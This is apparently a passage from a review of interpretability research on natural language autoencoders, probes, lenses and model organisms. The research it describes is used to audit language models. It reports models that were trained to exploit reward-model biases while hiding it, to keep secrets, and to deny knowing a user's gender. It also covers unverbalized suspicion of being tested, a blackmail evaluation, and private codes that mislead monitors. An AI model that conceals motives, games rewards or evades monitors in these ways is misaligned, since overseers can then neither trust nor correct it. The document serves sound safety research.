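The reader is a full copy of the subject model. Its input is a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the hidden state h in place of one token's embedding. The state usually comes from a layer about two thirds of the way through the subject model. The reader then writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.

The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h. Its input is the description inside another fixed prompt, without the original text. A learned affine map converts the reconstructor's state at the last token into an estimate ĥ.

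Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all states to length 1 and measure the error as the squared distance |h − ĥ|². They report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average state. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

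The two copies learn from the same error in different ways. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the description as input and h as the target. Derivatives of the error can't pass back through the reader's sampled words, so the reader is trained by reinforcement learning instead. In the versions for open models, the reader writes several descriptions of each state, and training makes the ones with the smallest errors more likely. A penalty keeps the reader's word probabilities close to what they were at the start of this stage.

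### What the warm start supplies

Both copies need preparation before this training. The reader has never processed a late-layer state in place of an embedding, and at first it writes nonsense. In some early runs without preparation, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize each one. They then train the reader to produce the summary from the state at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce the state from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

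For these summaries, Claude was instructed to list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words. One passage about Korean history stopped in the middle of a name, at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the name had to be completed as "Joseon Dynasty" and described the chronicle's formal style. Claude saw only the text, not the hidden state, so the reader first learns another model's guess about what the state might contain.

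The style of the summaries persists through the rest of training, and their content may too. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen descriptions that the reader already sometimes writes, so the reader may never try a kind of description that was missing from the summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the warm start introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

An NLA's starting point can affect how plausible its descriptions are, even when FVE barely changes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports that Zhang and Turner trained one NLA in the standard way and started another on implausible descriptions. The two NLAs had almost the same FVE, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge found 7.6 percent of the standard NLA's claims plausible and 0.7 percent of the other's.

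### Descriptions tested against known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested readers for three Claude models on five kinds of question with known answers. In one test, the subject model saw about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square always marked the right option or always marked a wrong one. A judge had to tell from the description whether the square marked right or wrong options.

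Scores rose during training on all five tests, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of classification questions, the reader for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 percent, so most of its score came from the warm start. The researchers expect that a model given the full text would do well on all five tests. The tests therefore show that the descriptions contain information about the prompt. Li and colleagues had already found that this is weak evidence of privileged information.

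In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that the subject model fails to report even when it has the text. They asked Qwen3 8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 prompt wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of four to eight states than when given the text itself.

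This is better evidence that a reader can reveal something that ordinary prompting misses. Still, the reader had been trained at length and the model given the text had not, so some of the gain may come from that training. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, inferred all three attributes from the text far more accurately than Qwen did, so a capable enough observer could get the information from the text.

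### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by intervention. In one experiment, the prompt gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model had to write the second. The reader's description of the state at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words such as "carrots", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the results, Δ, to change the state:

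h → h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength. With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines came out odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When the team replaced the whole state with the reconstruction of the edited description, the rhyme did not change.

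Because the edited text contains "mouse", the vector might just make that word more likely. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, a system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers bring a penalty and added the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers. But the original behavior was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

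Both experiments are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the reader. They show that the reconstructor turns words into directions that the subject model responds to. A researcher could in principle write the "rabbit" and "mouse" passages by hand and get a similar vector without running the reader.

### A planted motive

The most demanding test was an audit of a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

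An AI agent then questioned the model and examined its internals. The agent won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without one won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA helped agents connect an odd behavior, such as chocolate in an omelette, with reward models, but it did not help them find significantly more of the individual biases.

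The training texts for this NLA did not include the invented documents, but the reader began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights held what Haiku had learned from those documents. When a description named the Oxford study, the name could have come from the hidden state or from the reader. An auditor may not care which, because either source exposes the motive. A useful control for testing whether the state contained the motive would be to run the same reader on hidden states from an ordinary Haiku.

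One result suggests that the description depends on the hidden state. The successful reader worked on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from readers trained on a later layer included individual biases but not reward models. If the descriptions came entirely from the readers' own memory, the choice of layer would be less likely to matter.

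### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the states at 50 random tokens of each response from Opus 4.6 and counted the response as showing suspicion if any of the descriptions referred to being tested. This happened for 26 percent of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The rate was 16 percent on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test, and under 1 percent in ordinary conversations with users.

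No one can check these figures directly, so the researchers tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test. They compared tests with real use, added vectors that represent being tested, and rewrote prompts to be more realistic. The NLA measure generally moved in the expected direction, although several of the differences from rewriting prompts were within the noise. The measure is also incomplete. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer responses than a simple check of what the model wrote, because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

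Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but doubt that the evidence shows a belief. A state that recorded only how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same three changes. They make a similar objection to the even-number experiment, where the edited state might represent the instructions rather than what the model believes about its reward.

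### Themes, details and repeated claims

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the subject model has read. For instance, the description of the unfinished couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contains no such line.

To study such confabulations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model to split the Opus reader's descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, the reader's description for a passage about Korean historical records included a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage did not mention.

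Claims that recurred across the descriptions of a text's last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore advises users to read for themes and to trust a specific claim more when it appears at several positions. This is a rough guide, because the model that writes the descriptions could repeat the same false claim.

Deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, although this difference was a reason to expect it to fall.

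In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B and measured the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support. This share grew as the FVE improved, and so did the number of writing defects. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76 and 93 percent of claims were unsupported. In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a single description contained three different names, all wrong.

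These percentages may overstate the problem. The judge counted a claim as unsupported unless the source text stated or implied it, so even a correct report that the model was planning to write "rabbit" would be counted as unsupported. The original study and the reruns also used different models and judges, which may explain why the rate was flat in one and rose in the other.

### Perfect reconstruction from false descriptions

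Reconstruction can't guarantee that a description is true, even in principle. Suppose a reader writes "cat" whenever the state represents a dog and "dog" whenever it represents a cat. If the reconstructor learns the same convention, it recovers every state perfectly:

| State | Description | Rebuilt state | Reconstruction | Description true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | "cat" | Dog | Perfect | No |
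| Cat | "dog" | Cat | Perfect | No |

Denamganaï proves the general version. Let V be a reader, R its reconstructor, and σ any one-to-one relabelling of texts, such as the swap of "cat" and "dog". Apply σ to everything the reader writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. The round trip is then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where ∘ means that the function on the right acts first. The relabelling cancels, so every score that depends only on the round trip stays the same. A person who reads the new descriptions in plain English, however, now gets different claims. No FVE, however high, can therefore certify that a description means what it appears to mean.

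The warm start and the penalty both make such a convention less likely, because they tie the reader to ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for hidden codes by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Translation should expose a private swap of "cat" and "dog", because a reconstructor that had learned only the swap would probably read the French "chat" as "cat" and return the wrong animal. The results are good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but they do not show that the details are true, because a paraphrase also keeps false details.

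Codes can develop under other conditions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested small NLAs on hidden states from stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, so the true content was always known. In all five standard runs, the reader and reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. Replacing the reconstructor with a separately trained one largely removed the dependence on that wording but not the dependence on true claims, so the false wording was evidently a convention between the original pair.

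### Identifying a state and explaining it

Even a description in plain English can reconstruct a state well while being wrong about what the state does. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to locate the vector, the second can be deleted, or replaced with a false account of the model's purpose, without making the reconstruction worse.

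The second part may affect the reconstruction in practice. If it does, the reader is scored on how far its words move the estimate toward h, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld point out that this fits the deletion experiment, in which false claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. That experiment covered only claims about the input text, so it did not test whether reconstruction favors true claims about the model's reasoning.

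They contrast this with an intervention on Claude Haiku 3.5. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and an analysis suggested that it first represents Texas. When researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, this test could have exposed the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend confirming NLA readings with other methods, but Šekrst and Geld argue that such confirmation is hardest to get for hidden goals and deception, where researchers most want to use NLAs.

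### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto measured how much reconstruction depends on individual claims in the descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The test replaces one specific claim in a description with a false alternative and measures the change in the reconstruction score. On this study's scale, 0 is the score for a mismatched state and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions scored 0.84. Replacing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.02 for 4.2 percent of the 1,517 specific claims, and by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 percent.

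The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, a related test recovered a topic known to be in the state only 28 percent of the time. But the score mostly held after paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general subject of the text.

Linear probes also recovered specific facts from the states about a third as accurately as they recovered the general subject. Dingeto concludes that most details are missing from the state. This conclusion may be too strong, because a detail can be present in a form that a linear probe does not find. If many details are missing or hard to decode, the warm start could be one cause of confabulation, because it trained the reader on Claude's summaries to quote and name things whether or not the state preserves them.

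### Telling the true account from a close rival

A person who uses an NLA for oversight often has to decide which of several plausible accounts is correct. Denamganaï tested this kind of decision with the released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, using 96 and 93 real conversations. A model wrote a true account of some aspect of each conversation, then changed one or two claims to create false versions. A monitor ranked the accounts using the NLA description, the hidden state or the transcript.

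Denamganaï scores a monitor by the share of false accounts that it ranks below the true one, and then corrects for what the accounts give away by themselves:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the monitor's score when it receives evidence from the wrong conversation. If the floor is 0.60, a score of 0.65 gives a gain of 0.05/0.40, or 12.5 percent.

When the false accounts came from other conversations, monitors that used Qwen's NLA gained 58 to 74 percent. When the false accounts were close rivals to the true one, a language model reading the descriptions gained only 12 percent for Qwen and about 25 percent for Gemma. The same model gained 92 to 100 percent when it read the transcript instead. With an Activation Oracle's answer in place of the NLA description, the gain was 19 percent, and with logit lens tokens it was at most 7 percent.

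Private codes do not explain the weak results. For Qwen, the reconstructor from Gemma's NLA ranked the accounts about as well as Qwen's own. Gemma's reconstructor had some advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but neither NLA distinguished well between closely competing accounts. Denamganaï attributes this to training, which requires a description to identify its own state but never to rule out a similar alternative.

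A reader can answer all of these questions from the transcript, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer, which a reader can't determine from the transcript. Rerunning the model without the hint gives the correct label for this question. A linear probe could find this information in the hidden states of both models, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of the information.

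Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3 8B. Neither longer training nor changes to the method improved their NLAs on it. One reason they suggest is that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's probe result makes that less likely as a general explanation, although the two studies used different models and prompts.

### Changing the reward

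Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to using a single estimate. Suppose a state is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, with length 1. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions. But the average of left and right is zero, just like the average of all four, so the best single guess has the same expected squared error with or without the description, and the reader gets no reward for giving it.

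The alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the state, from which it must remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies halfway between right and up, the word "horizontal" shows that right is correct, so the description now receives a reward. Training combines the errors over many levels of noise.

| Subject model and training | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Accuracy on questions about the text |
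|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard | 83.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B, standard | 77.8% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B, standard | 81.3% | 77.5% |
| Apertus 8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions contained fewer unsupported claims and fewer writing defects, with little change in accuracy on these questions, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward favors descriptions that help predict the state, and false statements can also help predict it.

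Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. For the last 50 training steps, a judge raised the reward for claims it could confirm from the text and lowered it for false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but the reader became less likely to detect a concept that the researchers had added to the state. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and evasive, which avoids false statements. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the reward doesn't directly improve the accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning.

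They also gave the reader more inputs, including states from 28 layers and a weighted average of the states at earlier positions. These changes and the accuracy reward together improved most of their test scores.

Every score rose during the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the readers became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the method behind a mathematical answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information about the period or method may do little to reduce the reconstruction error, so training could replace it in the description with details that help more.

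Dingeto proposes changing the subject model instead. The method, RECAP, trains the model together with linear classifiers that must recover chosen facts from its hidden states. In the template world, new readers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia 160M, readers stated the chosen facts correctly only 44 to 46 percent of the time, but a separate probe could reliably tell true claims from false ones. RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, so it loses the main advantage of an NLA, which doesn't need them to be chosen.

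### In Anthropic's audits

Anthropic has mainly used NLAs to suggest explanations that its researchers then check in other ways. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched languages, and in one case before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. With a question-answering reader, someone would have had to think of asking about Russian, and the reader might have agreed with the suggestion, as the tests of leading questions showed.

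The computation an NLA requires limits how widely Anthropic can use the method. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each state, so reading every token of a transcript is impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens needs much less computation, but it returns single words. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the computation by averaging the states of neighboring tokens before describing them. Averaging helped expose passages in which a model had invented a record, because the signs were spread over many tokens. It made a secret word harder to find, because the word showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply.

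Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes research that can help with safety within about 18 months over a full account of how models work. The company's recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states. Investigations of a model's misconduct also often depend on what the model was representing when it acted.

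## Testing the methods on untrained networks and planted knowledge

Researchers can't normally check a readout against the true content of a hidden state, because nobody knows that content. But they can build cases where they know the answer beforehand. They can run a method on a network with random weights, where it should find nothing because the network has learned nothing. They can also train a model to keep a particular secret and check whether the method finds it.

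### Random labels for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe for parts of speech reads grammar from the hidden state or learns the task itself. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

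They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks. On its first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, giving a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags at the first layer than at the second, but its selectivity was higher at the second (31.4), so the first layer's small lead may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

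*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) applied the control task to a probe that prompts the language model itself. This probe scored 74.48 percent on the random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a hidden state can't contain the answers to a random task. A state that identifies a word contains everything needed to look up the word's tag.

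The control would be even harder to interpret for a trained reader, because a copy of a language model could probably memorize random tags for a whole vocabulary and still report real content faithfully. Changing the network that the reader examines is more informative.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes an equivalent test for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights and see whether it still finds something.

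In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of them. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which tokens activated the feature. On the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and randomized versions. Scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

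The descriptions of the random networks' features may still have been accurate. A random layer turns the same word into similar states each time, so a feature can respond reliably to that word. A high score therefore shows that a description fits its feature, but not that the network learned the feature. The networks did differ in how many different tokens their features responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they mostly still responded to only one or a few.

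*Dead Salmons* turns the comparison into a statistical test. If B random networks go through the same analysis as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Researchers trained probes on BERT's hidden states to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results at each layer were not statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 random networks. With 100 networks for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. Even random embeddings give "excellent" and "awful" different vectors, so a probe can learn which one is positive.

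They also repeated an experiment of Gurnee and Tegmark, who used probes to recover the locations of places, but kept the trained embeddings of Pythia 160M and randomized only the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in latitude and longitude, and a probe after the random layers still explained about 38 percent. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they were better than the random layers by a statistically clear margin. The model computes something about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

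The paper's summary lists feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction as methods that give plausible results on random networks. It does not list lenses, Patchscopes or trained readers, but researchers have run related controls on some of them. Geva and colleagues had people look for patterns in the top tokens of random vectors, Langedijk and colleagues fed noise to a decoder, and Li and colleagues gave readers the states of a model that had never learned the facts in question.

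A completely random network would be too easy a test for the logit lens, because a random unembedding matrix gives random tokens whatever the state contains. A harder test could follow one of Heap and colleagues' variants, which randomizes the layers but keeps the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. If the lens still returned words related to the text, the relation would have to come from those two matrices. Researchers would need to refit the tuned lens and the J-lens to each random network, since fitting is part of the method.

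Random layers would produce states unlike any in a trained reader's training data, so little could be concluded if the reader failed on them. A better control is a network identical to the subject model except that it lacks one piece of knowledge.

### Models with a secret

Researchers can create such a pair by fine-tuning a model to have a known secret or habit and keeping the original for comparison. They call the fine-tuned model a model organism. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds:

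- A "Taboo" model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- A second model follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
- A third answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. It always saw the prompt and the reply, and in most conditions it also received the output of one method. Ordinary prompts asked the Taboo model for a hint, while direct prompts demanded the secret. These are the percentages of correct guesses, except in the column for the encoded instruction, which shows how close the best of five guesses came in meaning:

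| What the auditor receives | Secret word, ordinary prompts | Secret word, direct prompts | Encoded instruction, direct prompts | User's gender, direct prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens whose embeddings are closest to the state | 85.1 | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder descriptions | 62.4 | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
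| A reply that the auditor starts with words such as "My secret is:" | not tested | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

The logit lens doubled the auditor's success with hints. To check that the improvement came from the planted word, Cywiński and colleagues applied the lens to the original model instead. The auditor's success fell to 19.4 percent, below its score with no lens, because the irrelevant tokens misled it.

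On direct prompts, every method mostly failed to find the word. The model can refuse without retrieving the word, so the hidden state may not contain it. For the other two secrets, writing the start of the model's reply for it worked far better than reading its states. This technique needs no access to the model's internals, so it belongs beside the text-only baseline in any comparison.

An earlier draft of the study reported much better results for the internal methods on the Taboo model. The researchers had trained that model only on conversations about the secret word, which biased its hidden states toward the word. They later added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data.

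### Traces of the training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how strong such a bias can be in 33 model organisms. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between the two hidden states at each of the first five tokens. They then read the average differences with Patchscopes and the logit lens.

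Between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the kind of organism and the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top token was "Culinary", even though the web texts were unrelated to cooking. An AI agent given these readouts and text steered by the same differences identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. The best agent without them did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions to the models.

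Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by adding a constant "baking" vector to its states, whatever the input. To test this, they took the fine-tuned model's states and replaced the component along the difference between the two models' states with the original model's component. All three fine-tuned models tested then predicted their training texts worse, and two predicted ordinary text better. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, although one model also learned the false facts less well.

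A method can therefore pass a planted-knowledge test by detecting a vector that is always present. Passing is then little evidence that the method could detect what a model is thinking about at one moment. The same concern applies to other audits of specially trained models, including the one that tested natural language autoencoders. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind.

### The same habit, trained in different ways

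Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the results depend on the training method. They gave 1-billion-parameter models one of three habits: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each habit and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. This produced 61 models in total.

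Success at detecting the habits varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods by ease of detection changed from one habit to the next. An activation oracle, for example, might easily detect a habit learned from example conversations but miss the same habit learned another way. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation is not just training noise. The habits were usually harder to find when the researchers had built them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterward.

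Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models, each on the outputs of a "teacher" model that already had the habit. The oracles identified the habit in 41.1 percent of cases for the directly trained models but only 16.3 percent for the students. The rate was 5.6 percent for students whose teachers had learned from preferences between answers. The researchers suggest that the students' rate is lower because their training data contains the habit only within the teacher's ordinary replies, without the unnatural style of purpose-made training data.

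Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. All the methods generally did better when the model could be compared with its original, but an auditor of a new commercial model may not be able to make that comparison.

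The study used small models and harmless habits, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. But it shows that one organism is too small a sample for ranking methods, because a reader that outperforms a lens on one planted secret could do worse than the lens when the same secret is planted differently.

### A label for each prompt

A constant trace helps less when the planted property changes from prompt to prompt, as it does in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most of the model's written remarks about tests but kept the symbol in its answers, so the symbol's presence or absence labels each prompt.

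When told in the system prompt that it was one of these models, the model wrote § on 99.7 percent of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on 2.6 percent of the harmful requests in a safety test. When the researchers used the system prompt to tell the model that the conversation was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1 percent on every dataset where they tried this. The symbol therefore depends on whether the model treats the conversation as a test, but the tests it recognizes are mostly those that look like exams.

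The researchers scored each method by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the symbol gets a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt without it. Suppose two prompts with the symbol score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2. The prompt with the symbol scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. Adding a constant to every score leaves the AUC unchanged.

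They built all the detectors on the original model, so none had learned what § means. These are the results at a position just before the model begins to reason:

| Dataset | Best linear probe | J-lens, Anthropic's word list | J-lens, longer word list | Activation oracle | Same model without oracle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.676 | 0.821 | 0.562 | 0.431 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.542 | 0.777 | 0.716 | 0.196 |
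| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.519 | 0.657 | 0.702 | 0.294 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.446 | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.531 | 0.717 | 0.632 | 0.362 |

The J-lens has either the highest or the lowest median of the three methods, depending on which words count as signs of a test. Its highest median comes from the version that also subtracts the score of words about real use. No method did clearly better than chance on Triggers.

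The BBH results deserve little weight because every prompt in that dataset begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians are 0.527 for the probe, 0.519 and 0.657 for the two J-lens versions, and 0.562 for the oracle.

Even these figures are probably too high for some methods, because the researchers tried 10 probes, 22 J-lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts and picked the best after scoring them. This selection affects the last column, which uses the readout that was best for the oracle. When the model without oracle training could use its own best readout instead, its median rose from 0.362 to 0.580, only about 0.05 below the oracle's.

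A method could read the state correctly and still score low, because the model may not recognize the test until later, while it reasons. However, scores from later in the reasoning were mostly no better.

### Interventions that create their own effect

With planted knowledge, researchers can check whether a readout is correct, but not whether the model uses the direction it was read from. To test that, they change the hidden state along the direction and see how the output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this intervention can change the output as expected even when the model does not normally use the direction.

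To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher replaces only that part of a state:

h_B → h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

where h_A and h_B are the states from prompts A and B. The patch changes the answer if the two states differ along v and if the later layers respond to changes along v. The problem is that two unrelated directions can each supply one of these properties.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The later layers ignore the first. They would respond to the second, but it is 0 on every real prompt. Prompt A gives the state (1, 0) and prompt B gives (−1, 0). Patching from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2 adds (1, 1) to B's state, which becomes (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the answer changes through a pathway that the model never uses on these prompts. If the researcher instead replaces B's whole state with A's, it becomes (1, 0) and the answer stays the same.

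Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in GPT-2. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John hands over some milk, and the model correctly names Mary as the recipient. The team searched inside a feed-forward step for a direction that would make the model favor the wrong name. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effects they reported. Patching along the direction reduced the gap between the two names' logits by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole step increased it by 8 percent. Such directions should be common inside feed-forward steps. The vector there has many more dimensions than the step's output, so many directions have no effect on what the step writes. Makelov and colleagues consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem, and confirmed one direction there with further experiments.

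Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They think the patch reveals how the network spreads information over several directions. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patches in the feed-forward layers changed the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2 percent of trials.

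Their main technical argument is that the test for an illusion can wrongly reject a direction that carries the signal. The test removes the part of v that the next weights ignore and checks whether the effect survives. They apply it to a toy network with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), so the output equals x and the third value carries the signal. With x = 1, patching in the third value from a run with x = 5 correctly gives 5. Patching along only the part of its direction that the output weights respond to gives 1.8, so the test rejects the direction.

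This counterexample works only because the remaining part is shorter than 1. If that part is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5 again. But this network's output depends on only one direction, so the rescaled test would accept any direction that has an effect, including an illusory one. The toy network therefore can't show how well the test works in a real layer. The comparison with patching the whole state doesn't have this problem, and in GPT-2 it is good evidence that the direction's effect was not part of the model's normal computation.

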